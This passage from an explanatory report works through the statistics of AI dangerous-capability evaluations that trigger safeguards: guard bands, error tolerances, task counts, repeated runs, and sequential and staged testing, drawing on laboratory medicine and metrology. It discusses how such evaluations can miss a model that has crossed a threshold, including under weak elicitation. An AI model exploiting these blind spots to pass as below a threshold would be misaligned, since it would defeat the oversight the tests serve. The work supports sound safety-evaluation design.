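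Another objection is that simulations exaggerate the harm, because doctors do not act on one number. Researchers have tried to make the third step more realistic. For glucose meters, the error grid sorts each pair of true and measured values into five zones, from clinically accurate to a dangerous failure to treat. The original zones were based on the judgement of a small group of experts, and later versions were based on the judgement of more experts. Hyohdoh and colleagues instead analysed 65 million test results from 99,000 patients to find the values at which doctors actually repeated a test or started a drug.

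The calculator simulates running the same sample again, so it also leaves out day-to-day changes in the patient and mistakes in taking or storing the blood. *Computer simulation approaches to evaluate the interaction between analytical performance characteristics* (Çubukçu, 2025) introduced a second tool that can simulate a new sample and include bias. Ignoring these errors makes a test look safer than it is, but ignoring the doctor's judgement has the opposite effect. Without data on both, nobody can tell whether the resulting specification is too strict or too loose.

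The most serious gap is the lack of evidence about patients' health. Bossuyt (2026), in *Frameworks of health outcomes for performance specifications in laboratory medicine*, says that most studies so far have used stand-ins for health, such as the diagnosis. Of the 82 studies that Smith and colleagues reviewed, eight estimated effects on health, all of devices for controlling blood sugar. They predicted these effects with models that follow simulated patients through a series of measurements and insulin doses and record when their blood sugar goes too high or too low. Two others went on to predict, also from a model, the cost of each additional year of healthy life from a more precise meter.

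A direct trial would be hard to run because, as Loh and colleagues point out, it could mean deliberately giving some patients a less accurate test and possibly the wrong treatment. Their alternatives are to compare patients before and after a laboratory changes its method, or to run several methods on the same samples and check whether doctors would have made different decisions. A before-and-after comparison can use changes that laboratories are already making, but a new method may also alter how quickly results arrive, which makes it harder to attribute any improvement to precision.

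## How precise must an AI evaluation be when its score triggers safeguards?

An AI developer can reason as a laboratory does, but has one new model to classify instead of thousands of patients. The requirement in this section is derived from textbook statistics and is not established practice. None of the safety frameworks described earlier limits the standard error of such a score, and the tolerances in the examples are only illustrations.

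### From two tolerances to a standard error

The developer first has to state the decision, which here is to apply the safeguards if the measured score reaches the action limit and otherwise to release the model without them. The threshold has to be a score, such as 50% on a defined kind of task.

The developer then chooses three numbers:

- β (beta), the tolerated rate of missed crossings for a model whose true score is exactly at the threshold T
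- D, a distance below the threshold at which the developer wants to avoid most false alarms
- α (alpha), the tolerated rate of false alarms for a model D points below the threshold.

A model exactly at the threshold is the hardest to catch, so the tester will miss models further above it at a rate lower than β. The developer needs D because no practical test can distinguish a true score of 49.9% from one of 50%. Choosing D means accepting frequent false alarms for models less than D below the threshold.

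Call the action limit A. If the scores of a model at T scatter in a bell curve with standard error σ, the tester misses the model whenever its score falls below A. To keep the chance of this at β, the developer sets

A = T − z₁₋β σ.

The symbol z₁₋β is the number of standard errors that leaves a share β of the curve beyond it. It is 1.28 for a share of 10%, 1.65 for 5% and 2.33 for 1%. The symbol z₁₋α means the same for α. A model with a true score of T − D sets off a false alarm if it scores A or more, so A must also be at least z₁₋α standard errors above T − D. Both margins have to fit into the distance D, which gives

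σ ≤ D / (z₁₋α + z₁₋β).

Suppose the threshold is 50%, D is 10 points, β is 1% and α is 10%. The standard error can then be at most 10 / (1.28 + 2.33), or about 2.8 points. The action limit is 2.33 standard errors below the threshold, at about 43.6%, so the guard band is about 6.4 points wide.

*Sample sizes required*, a page of NIST's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of independent yes-or-no items needed to detect a change in a proportion, such as a rise in defective products from 10% to 20%. For the AI evaluation, the formula gives 321 tasks. A recommended correction, which accounts for the fact that a model can only solve a whole number of tasks, adds 10 more, so the developer needs roughly 330. If 144 or more correct answers out of 330 trigger safeguards, an exact calculation gives a 0.9% chance of missing a model whose true success rate is 50% and a 10% chance of a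 false alarm for a model whose true rate is 40%.

The table shows what this rule would do with other models.

| True score | Chance that the developer applies safeguards |
|---|---|
| 35% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 45% | 70% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 55% | over 99.99% |

If a test of this precision is set to catch nearly every model at 50%, it would also trigger safeguards 70% of the time for a model at 45%, which does not need them.

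Inspectors in industry have long put guard bands on whichever side of a limit suits the decision. JCGM gives an example from speed enforcement, where the police need clear evidence before they fine a driver. With a speed limit of 100 km/h and a radar uncertainty of 2%, they would have to measure about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure the driver was speeding. A developer that wanted similarly clear evidence before applying safeguards would set the action limit above 50%.

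This all assumes that the test is unbiased. An allowance for downward bias is subtracted from D, as before, and also from the action limit.

### How much worse is a missed crossing?

The 1% and 10% in the example need a reason behind them, and the costs of the two errors can supply one. Let P be the probability, given the test result, that the model has crossed the threshold. Withholding the safeguards has an expected cost of P × C(missed crossing), and applying them has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C(false alarm). Applying them is cheaper when

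P > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(missed crossing)).

If missing a crossing is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should apply the safeguards once the probability of a crossing exceeds 1%. The cutoff rises to 50% if the two errors are equally bad.

The rule is standard in decision theory. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives it for an AI system that decides whether to keep a donated kidney in the usual allocation order, and reports results for seven cost ratios from 0.1 to 9. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers from a model.

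If the developer knew little about the model before the test, P depends only on how many standard errors the score is from the threshold. The cutoff probability then equals β, so a 1% tolerance for missed crossings implies that a missed crossing is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The relative harm of the two errors determines the action limit for a given standard error, but how small the standard error should be still depends on α and D, or on the price of extra tasks.

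The next table keeps α at 10% and D at 10 points and changes only the cost ratio.

| Cost of a missed crossing, in false alarms | Cutoff probability (β) | Largest standard error (points) | Action limit | Independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.8 | 50.0% | 50 |
| 9 | 10% | 3.9 | 45.0% | 170 |
| 19 | 5% | 3.4 | 44.4% | 220 |
| 99 | 1% | 2.8 | 43.6% | 330 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 2.3 | 42.9% | 480 |
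| 9,999 | 0.01% | 2.0 | 42.6% | 630 |

Raising the ratio from 99 to 9,999 treats a missed crossing as about a hundred times as bad, but it less than doubles the number of tasks and lowers the action limit by only one point. The tails of a bell curve thin out quickly, so a slightly wider margin removes most of the remaining misses. A developer therefore doesn't need to know the ratio accurately, although it does matter whether it is nearer 1 or 100. At very high ratios, it is doubtful that the bell curve still applies, because nobody can check that a real evaluation misses only one model in 10,000.

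Estimates of the costs are very rough. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describe their parameter values as illustrative. Suppose, using invented figures, that a missed crossing raised that damage by 0.1% for six months and a false alarm cost a developer $2.5 million. The missed crossing would cost $250 million, as much as 100 false alarms. Across the 90% interval, this ratio would run from 20 to 200, but the number of tasks required would run only from about 220 to 380.

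The number of prompts a test needs depends much more on the size of the difference it has to detect than on how much worse an unsafe release is than an unnecessary delay. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. To distinguish a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts from one that does so half as often, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a single harmful answer. The number rises to 9,204 for a harm rate of 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. If the regulator thought an unsafe release was only 10 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, each test would need about half as many prompts.

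Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose error rates without calculating how bad each error would be. They argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so studies of how much a model helps people do harm should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, with a 5% false alarm rate. This is stricter than the usual standard in behavioural science, which accepts a 20% chance of a miss. But it still allows a 5% chance of a miss, the same as the false alarm rate, so it doesn't give misses the extra weight that the argument calls for. In the example with a threshold of 50%, meeting these error rates would take about 275 tasks.

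### Why can't repeated runs replace tasks?

A developer with 100 good tasks might hope to reach the required precision by running each one several times. But repeated runs average out only the variation within tasks, meaning between a model's attempts at the same one. If there are N independent tasks and R runs of each, the variance of the score is

(variance between tasks + variance within tasks / R) / N.

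Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested how much repeating an evaluation narrows its error bars. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repeat runs mostly confirmed the first result. For the median model, unlimited runs would divide the score's variance by only 1.34, narrowing the error bars by 14%. For the model that gained most, the error bars would narrow by 23%.

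The table shows how many tasks would give the same precision as 330 tasks run once. It compares Zhou and colleagues' median model with Miller's case, in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

| Runs per task | Tasks needed (median model) | Total runs | Tasks needed (even spread) | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | 330 | 330 | 330 |
| 2 | 288 | 576 | 220 | 440 |
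| 5 | 263 | 1,315 | 154 | 770 |
| Unlimited | 246 | – | 110 | – |

The developer with 100 tasks cannot meet the requirement in either case.

A tester who counts every run as an independent result can easily overlook the mistake. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each, in two sessions of four runs. It never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10. Treating the 512 runs in one session as independent gives a standard error of 1.75 points, well within the permitted 2.8. For the wider population of similar tasks, the formula above gives about 3.0 points, so the session fails the requirement. Zhou and colleagues found that error bars calculated from pooled runs were about half as wide as they should be for new problems.

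Repeated runs work well for measuring how a model performs on one fixed set of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point improvement on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Repeated runs would be enough if a developer defined its threshold as a score on one fixed test, but the threshold would then cover only performance on those tasks.

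Repeated runs may help more when evaluating agents on long tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, found that one model's score on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679 between runs, even though the software started in an identical state each time. The average score doesn't show how much repetition would help. In the February 2026 announcement of its statistical methods, NIST mentions two sets of reasoning questions on which models scored about 83% on average. On the questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent from run to run but varied more between questions. On the questions about logical fallacies, they varied more from run to run and less between questions.

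A small pilot can settle the matter for a particular test. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per task, which is enough to estimate both parts of the variance. The most efficient number of runs is then

√((variance within tasks / variance between tasks) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run)).

On their benchmark, repeating tasks becomes worthwhile once a new task costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per task are best when it costs about 88 times as much. Writing a realistic cyber task can easily cost more than that, so several runs per task may be sensible. However, repeated runs only somewhat reduce the number of tasks needed.

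### What if there are only 20 tasks?

Many agent tests have far fewer than 330 tasks because each task can take weeks to build. Suppose a developer has 20 independent tasks, sets the threshold at a 50% success rate, and accepts at most a 1% chance of missing a model that has reached it. A model exactly at the threshold solves four or fewer tasks 0.6% of the time and five or fewer 2.1% of the time, so the developer has to apply safeguards to any model that solves five or more.

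This rule meets the tolerance for missed crossings but does little to prevent false alarms. A model with a true score of 40% would trigger the safeguards 95% of the time, and one at 20% would trigger them 37% of the time. Only a model far below the threshold, at around 10%, would usually be cleared. A small test can still support a safe decision if the developer is willing to apply safeguards to most models.

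The usual standard error is also unreliable for such tests. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the ordinary 95% error bars contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and they contained it less often with fewer questions. If a model fails every task, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to always fail.

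For independent tasks, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula that stays between 0 and 100%, or a Bayesian interval. Exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals are also safe but tend to be wider than necessary. The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution describing what the tester believed before the test, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a flat prior, which treats every true score as equally likely. After s successes on n tasks, the updated distribution of the true score is a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions, with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1.

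This method gives the developer the probability to use in the cost rule. Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate on a simulated network attack, and a model fails all ten attempts, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. With a flat prior, there is still a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) that its true success rate is above 10%. If a missed crossing is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should apply the safeguards whenever this chance is above 1%, so it should apply them here. Bringing the chance below 1% would take 43 failures in a row, or 458 if the threshold were a 1% success rate. Because all the attempts are on one network, even 458 failures would be little evidence about the model's ability to attack a different one.

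Before any test, the flat prior gives a 90% chance that the success rate is above 10%, which is far too high if no earlier model has come close to that rate. A more realistic prior would clear the model sooner, but a developer that chose its own prior could also use it to explain away a worrying result. Partly for this reason, Bowyer and colleagues prefer flat priors, which let the data determine the error bars. A developer that wants a stronger prior should commit to it before the test.

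Small tests also often contain related tasks, such as several attacks on the same network. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, even the standard error that accounts for grouping failed on small tests. The only method that worked at every test size was a Bayesian one in which each group had its own success rate, which varied around the model's overall rate.

Kaur warns against dividing the number of tasks by the design effect and putting the result into the formula for an exact interval, because that formula requires a whole number of independent trials. The design effect is still useful for planning. With ten tasks from each source and a correlation ρ of 0.1, it is 1.9, so the evaluation needs about 630 tasks instead of 330.

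The tester also has to decide what counts as one trial. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, basing each on the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would start from the beginning with a different expert. Published results do not always make the unit clear. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and readers cannot work out from the report what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

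### Simulating the next model

The formula for σ controls the error rates at two chosen scores, 50% and 40% in the example. It does not give the probability that the next model will be misclassified, because that also depends on where the model's true score is likely to be. The clinical simulations estimated misclassification rates using a population of patients. An AI evaluation could instead use a distribution of plausible true scores for the next model.

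JCGM's guide for inspectors provides a template for deciding how precise an evaluation must be. In its example, a machine makes electrical resistors, 90% of which are within the specified limits. An inspector measures each resistor with a known uncertainty and rejects any that come too close to a limit. Out of 100 resistors, the inspector accepts 84, including one that is outside the limits, and rejects 16, including seven that are within them. The calculation combines the spread of the resistors' actual resistance with the spread of the measurement error.

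A simulation for an AI evaluation could have five steps:

1. Draw a true score from the distribution for the next model.
2. Draw a set of tasks and runs, add any bias, and calculate the measured score.
3. Compare the measured score with the action limit and record whether the decision was right.
4. Repeat this perhaps 10,000 times, count the missed crossings and false alarms, and weight them by their costs.
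5. Change the number of tasks or the action limit and start again.

If both the true scores and the error follow bell curves, a tester can calculate the rates without random draws. The table shows rates calculated this way for the test with a standard error of 2.8 points and an action limit of 43.6%. In every row, the plausible true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Expected score of the next model | Chance that it has crossed 50% | Chance of a missed crossing | Chance of a false alarm |
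|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 0.004% | 7% |
| 40% | 16% | 0.02% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.04% | 23% |

Missed crossings are much rarer than the 1% tolerance suggests, because most models above the threshold are well above it. False alarms are more common than the 10% tolerance suggests. For example, 57% of alarms would be false if the developer expects a score of 40%, because many of the plausible true scores lie inside the guard band. Counting every false alarm as an error is a little harsh, since a model with a true score of 49% is nearly as capable as one at 50%.

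The shape of the distribution also matters. Suppose the next model has an 80% chance of being a modest improvement, with a score around 35% (standard deviation 3 points), and a 20% chance of being a leap, with a score around 60% (standard deviation 5 points). The expected score is still 40% and the overall spread is about the same as before, but the chance of a false alarm falls from 21% to about 2% because few plausible scores are near the threshold.

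A developer could get the distribution from several sources, the simplest being the scores of earlier models. The developer would center the distribution on the latest model's score plus the typical gain from one model to the next, and use the scatter of past gains as the spread. Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the trend of AI progress in a similar way, to notice when a model departs from it. As in the clinical simulations, the spread will be too wide unless the tester subtracts the variance caused by measurement error.

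Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another source. They would use results from older models to estimate how scores on ordinary benchmarks relate to how much a model helps with harmful tasks. Evaluators could then use a new model's benchmark scores, which are cheap to obtain, to forecast the result of the expensive study with human participants before running it. The spread of past forecasts around the actual results could serve as the distribution.

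Both methods rely on few models and assume that future models will follow the past trend. A manufacturer can measure thousands of resistors from one machine, but a developer releases only a handful of leading models, each made differently. The trend may also break just when a dangerous ability appears. A sensible precaution is to run the simulation with several distributions, including one with a large leap, and use the strictest result.

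Researchers can measure the distribution of a small model's scores directly by training it many times, but retraining a leading language model hundreds of times would cost far too much. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a system that uses a smartphone's magnetic sensor to find its position in a mine. They allow the system into use only if at least 95% of the trained versions score several times better than chance. One setup easily passed a test based on its average score, but its 5th-percentile score was less than a tenth of the chance level. They also based another of their limits on the guard band in JCGM's guide, so guard bands have at least one precedent in AI evaluation.

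The bell-shaped error in step 2 is another assumption. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models tests that can reveal an ability only if the AI system has it, so the result is never too high and is often too low. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of a miss is e^(−rd), where d is how far the system is past the threshold and r is the sensitivity of the tests. The tests always miss a system exactly at the threshold, so no amount of testing could bring β down to 1% there. The developer would have to set the limit lower or accept some delay in noticing a crossing. This one-sided error describes a test with weak elicitation better than the bell curve does, and a simulation could include both kinds of error.

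A simulation can also show whether more precision is worth its cost. For the developer that expects a score of 40%, going from 330 to 1,320 tasks would halve the standard error and narrow the guard band to match. The chance of a false alarm would fall from 21% to 9%, and the chance of a missed crossing from 0.02% to 0.01%. At the invented costs of $2.5 million for a false alarm and $250 million for a missed crossing, the expected saving is about $310,000, or a little over $300 for each extra task. Almost all of it comes from avoiding false alarms, because the guard band already prevents most missed crossings. If an extra task costs less than $300 to write and run, the expected saving covers the cost of the extra tasks the first time the developer uses the larger test.

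## How should the requirement tighten as scores approach the threshold?

The evaluation with 330 tasks clears a model with a true score of 40% about nine times out of ten. If the next model has a true score of 48%, still below the 50% threshold, the same evaluation triggers the safeguards about 94% of the time. Clearing that model reliably would take a much more precise score.

The limit from the last section was σ ≤ D / (z₁₋α + z₁₋β), where D is the distance below the threshold at which the developer wants to avoid most false alarms. For fixed tolerances, the permitted standard error is proportional to D. If D halves, the standard error has to halve too, and that takes four times as many tasks. For a threshold near 50%, with D in percentage points, the number of independent pass-or-fail tasks is roughly

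2,500 × (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / D².

The table keeps the tolerances at 1% for missed crossings and 10% for false alarms.

| Distance D (points) | Largest standard error (points) | Action limit | Independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.5 | 37.1% | 80 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 43.6% | 330 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 46.8% | 1,300 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 48.7% | 8,100 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 49.4% | 32,500 |

A test with 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, could resolve a difference of about 8 points if its tasks were independent. Related tasks increase the number needed. With ten tasks from each source and a correlation of 0.1 among them, resolving 2 points would take more than 15,000 tasks. Far from the threshold, fewer than 20 tasks can separate a model at 10% from one at 50% with the same tolerances.

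### At the threshold itself

Adding tasks does not help with a model exactly at the threshold. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, prove this for factory approvals, in which customers often require a capability index of at least 1.33. The index measures how comfortably a supplier's products stay within their specified limits, and the supplier typically estimates it from 20 to 50 measurements. The probability of approval is approximately

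Φ(√n × (true index − 1.33) / σ_C),

where n is the number of measurements and σ_C describes how much the estimate scatters. If the true index is 1.33, the expression in brackets is zero whatever n is, so the probability tends to one half as the sample grows. (The proof does not cover a process centred exactly between its two limits, where the probability may tend to something else.)

Jiang and Yang also resampled real data on 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, each measured 32 times. For most dimensions the decision almost never changed, but for 7.8% more than one resample in five reversed it.

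Their remedy is to require an estimate that exceeds the limit by a margin of κ/√n, where κ (kappa) depends on the tolerated error rate. If κ is 1.645 × σ_C, a process at exactly 1.33 passes only 5% of the time. With 32 measurements and σ_C at about 1, the margin is 0.29, so the supplier needs an estimate of about 1.62. Four times as many measurements would halve the margin.

The 6.4-point guard band in the AI example is the same kind of margin, with κ = 2.33 × 50, or about 116 points.

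A margin moves the point at which a model has an even chance of triggering the safeguards to the action limit, so a model with a true score of 43.6% now triggers them half the time. That is an improvement if a false alarm for this model does much less harm than failing to trigger the safeguards for a model with a true score of 50%.

### Are the likeliest errors the least harmful?

Errors are most likely near the threshold, but they may also do the least harm there. Diabetes is diagnosed at an HbA1c of 6.5%, and telling a patient at 6.6% that they do not have it matters less than making the same mistake with a patient at 7.2%, who is more likely to benefit from treatment. By the same argument, a developer should not pay for thousands of tasks to distinguish a model at 49% from one at 51%, because the two are almost equally dangerous.

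Suppose the harm from a missed crossing grows in proportion to how far the model is above the threshold. If each point adds harm h and the model is d points above, the expected loss is

h × d × Φ(−d/σ).

The table applies this to a test with a standard error of 5 points and no guard band, with h set to 1.

| Distance above the threshold (points) | Chance of a missed crossing | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
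| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.42 |
| 3.75 | 23% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 16% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 0.23 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0.02 |

The expected loss is zero at the threshold and peaks about 0.75 standard errors above it, at 0.17 × h × σ. A developer who wants to keep that peak below some limit therefore needs the same standard error however close the next model is to the threshold. Quadrupling the number of tasks only halves the peak. A guard band of 2.33 standard errors reduces it more than a hundredfold but causes more false alarms.

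If every missed crossing causes the same loss, the expected loss is proportional to the chance of a miss, which is highest at the threshold, so the requirement should tighten as scores approach it.

In many real cases, a miss probably causes both a fixed harm c and a harm h × d that grows with the distance d above the threshold. The expected loss is then (c + h × d) × Φ(−d/σ), where σ is the standard error. This loss is highest at the threshold when c is more than about 1.25 × h × σ. With a standard error of 5 points, c would have to exceed the harm from about 6.3 points of extra capability.

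Proportional harm is a reasonable description of AI safeguards under two conditions. The danger has to rise gradually with the score, as it might if a model that answers slightly more virology questions gives a novice slightly more help. The developer also has to have set the threshold where the benefit of the safeguards just equals their cost, since otherwise leaving them out already does harm at the threshold. A fixed cost is more realistic in three situations:

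- The ability arrives in a step. A model that gets through 31 of the 32 stages of a network attack may be of little use to an attacker who needs the last one.
- A rule attaches consequences to the threshold. Under California's SB-53, a developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty even if the model is only slightly over the line.
- The developer cannot withdraw the model, for example because it has published the weights. If users later raise the model's capability by g points, a miss at the threshold eventually does harm h × g. Once g exceeds 1.25 standard errors, the threshold is the worst place for a miss.

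For a hosted model whose score rises smoothly with danger, the objection is strong enough to rule out pursuing the last few points of precision. In the other cases, an error near the threshold has serious consequences, but applying the safeguards may still be easier than determining which side of the threshold the model is on.

A developer can also set different tolerances for minor and serious misses. It might accept a 10% chance of missing a model whose true score is 50%, but only a 0.1% chance for one at 60%. About 80 tasks would satisfy both limits, although the false-alarm rate would exceed 10% for any model less than about 14 points below the threshold.

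### The smallest distance worth resolving

Schools and licensing bodies face a similar problem when they test whether candidates have mastered a subject. Their tests usually have an "indifference region" around the cut point (Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai, 2011, *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing*). Candidates in this region are so close to the cut that neither passing nor failing them would be a serious error, so testers do not try to classify them reliably.

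An AI developer can apply safeguards by default to any model whose true score might lie between T − D and the threshold T. D is then the smallest distance from the threshold that the evaluation needs to resolve, and the developer can choose it by weighing the burden of unnecessary safeguards against the effort of a more precise evaluation.

Suppose a task costs $300 to write and run and a false alarm costs $2.5 million. Reducing D from 5 points to 2 takes about 6,800 more tasks, or $2.0 million. The extra precision is most useful for a model at about 48%, whose chance of a false alarm falls from 81% to 10%. Even if the developer knew the next model would be at 48%, the expected saving would be only $1.8 million, so the extra tasks would not be worth buying for a single model. They could be worth buying if several later models were also in this range and the tasks stayed secret long enough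 to reuse.

### Guard bands and screening tests

Metrology has standard names for these choices, given in OIML's guide JCGM 106. Simple acceptance means comparing a measurement directly with the limit. Guarded acceptance means accepting only items that measure inside the limit by a margin. Guarded rejection means rejecting only items that measure outside it by a margin, as the police do before fining a driver for speeding. To prove that a product meets its specification, the international standard ISO 14253-1 uses guarded acceptance by default, with a margin of two standard uncertainties, which keeps the chance of accepting a bad item at or below 2.3%.

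Clearing an AI model corresponds to accepting an item, so the guard band in the AI example is a form of guarded acceptance.

Simple acceptance can still work if the measurement is precise enough. Under one rule for approving measuring instruments, the inspector may ignore uncertainty at the limit only if twice the standard uncertainty is no more than a third of the instrument's maximum permitted error. A safety framework could likewise state the largest permitted standard error next to each threshold. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a score just below the threshold is good evidence that the model's capability is below it.

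OIML's guide also has an example of a screening test followed by a more careful one. Nandrolone is a banned growth promoter that occurs naturally in some animals, so a limit of 2.00 µg/L separates natural from suspicious levels. The laboratory's screening test has a standard deviation of 0.20 µg/L. The laboratory treats a sample as suspect only at 2.37 µg/L or above, and then runs a confirmation test. That margin is 1.83 standard deviations instead of the usual 1.65, because the standard deviation is a rough estimate from only ten samples. A developer that estimates its standard error from a small pilot should widen its guard band for the same reason.

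The nandrolone screen's margin is a poor model for AI safeguards because it is set to protect farmers from false suspicion. As a result, the screen misses a sample exactly at the limit about 95% of the time. A screen for dangerous capabilities needs its margin below the threshold, so that every model not clearly below the threshold gets the full test.

For example, a developer could start with 100 of its 330 tasks and clear any model that solves 34 or fewer. Every other model would attempt the remaining 230 tasks, and the developer would apply safeguards to any that solved at least 144 of the 330. For a model with a true success rate of 50%, the chance of a miss stays just under 1%. A model with a true success rate of 30% would be cleared after the first 100 tasks about 84% of the time.

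The screen could also be a different, cheaper test, such as multiple-choice questions before a long agent task. But it must not systematically underestimate capability, because a model it wrongly clears never gets the better test.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed an extreme form of staged testing that checks the evidence after every task. Bartroff and colleagues set out the method. The tester compares two possible true scores, here 50% and 40%, and keeps a running total of the evidence. Each success adds ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.223, and each failure adds ln(0.5/0.6), or −0.182. With error tolerances of β = 1% and α = 10%, the developer applies safeguards when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), or 2.29, and clears the model when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), or −4.50. A model that solves every task triggers safeguards after 11 tasks,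 and one that fails every task is cleared after 25.

The table compares the average number of tasks under the three designs. The last column uses Wald's own approximations.

| True score | Single test | Screen, then full test | Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 330 | 100 | 45 |
| 30% | 330 | 140 | 75 |
| 40% | 330 | 300 | 190 |
| 45% | 330 | 325 | 250 |
| 50% | 330 | 330 | 110 |
| 60% | 330 | 330 | 40 |

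Wald's test uses the most tasks on models between 40% and 50%, where the decision is hardest, and the developer does not need to know in advance how close the model is to the threshold. But the inverse-square rule still applies. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, gives a general lower limit on the number of observations, about log(1/α) divided by the divergence between the two hypotheses, a measure of how differently they predict the results. For two nearby success rates, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the distance D between them. If D shrinks from 10 points to 5 and then 2, the average number of tasks for a model at the lower edge rises from 190 to about 760 and then 4,800.

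*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI evaluations, reaches a similar conclusion about comparing two models. How much the benchmark can be shortened depends on how far apart the models are, and comparing close ones may take almost the whole benchmark.

The reduction in sessions from sequential testing can also look larger than it is in published comparisons. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that distinguishing an 85% reliable AI agent from a 95% reliable one takes about 58 sessions with Wald's sequential test and 184 with a fixed sample. The 184 figure comes from a very cautious general bound, though, and an ordinary fixed-sample test with 5% error rates in both directions would need about 90.

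Wald's test has no maximum length, so testers usually cap it, and a careless cap can push error rates well above their targets. Bartroff and colleagues simulated a mastery test with 1,136 real exam questions and a cap of 50 per candidate. The test was supposed to fail only 5% of candidates at the lower edge of the proficient range, but it failed 16%. Most candidates reached the cap, and the usual rule for deciding their results was not designed to meet the 5% target. Changing the final cutoff brought the rate back to 5%. Failing a proficient candidate corresponds to missing that a model has crossed the threshold, so an AI developer with a limited stock of tasks could make the same mistake. The developer should simulate the whole procedure, including the cap, before using it.

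A tester can make the result even less reliable by checking an ordinary test repeatedly and stopping when the result looks good. With five equally spaced looks, each using a cutoff meant for a 5% error rate, the actual error rate is about 14%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method from clinical trials that uses one stricter cutoff at every look. For five looks, the cutoff rises from 1.96 standard errors to 2.41. One of the paper's stopping rules suits safeguards because it ends testing once the score is confidently above or below a chosen threshold.

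Other rules stop testing at a fixed precision, which is less useful here. Arviv and colleagues cut the cost of scoring 206 vision-language models by 80% by stopping when each score was known to within 2.5 points. That is more precise than necessary for a model 30 points below a threshold, but not precise enough for one 2 points below. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a similar tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. In nine trials, each with about 200 questions and ten runs per question, the tool would have skipped 57% to 97% of planned runs. The resulting scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

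Pilditch's tool deliberately waits longer before it stops testing when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a single rare success can reveal a dangerous ability. He also suggests spending the effort saved by stopping early on tests near capability boundaries. For a safeguard decision, the tester could do this by requiring more precision as the score gets closer to the threshold.

### Choosing tasks near the cut score

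A developer can also make each task count for more. If a model at the threshold would almost always pass a task, the result says little about which side of the threshold a model is on. Item response theory, the statistics behind many educational tests, describes each task by its difficulty and its discrimination, which is how sharply success rises with ability. In a common version, the information a task provides is

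a² × P × (1 − P),

where a is the discrimination and P is the chance that a model of a given ability succeeds. As *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes, this is highest when passing and failing are about equally likely. If tasks discriminate equally well, 100 tasks that a model at the threshold passes half the time are worth about 280 that it passes 90% of the time, or nearly 1,300 that it passes 98% of the time.

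*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) examined how much each question revealed about a model of middling ability. On three benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, a small number of questions supplied most of the information. On a fourth, SimpleSafety, the information was spread more evenly, so choosing questions carefully helped less.

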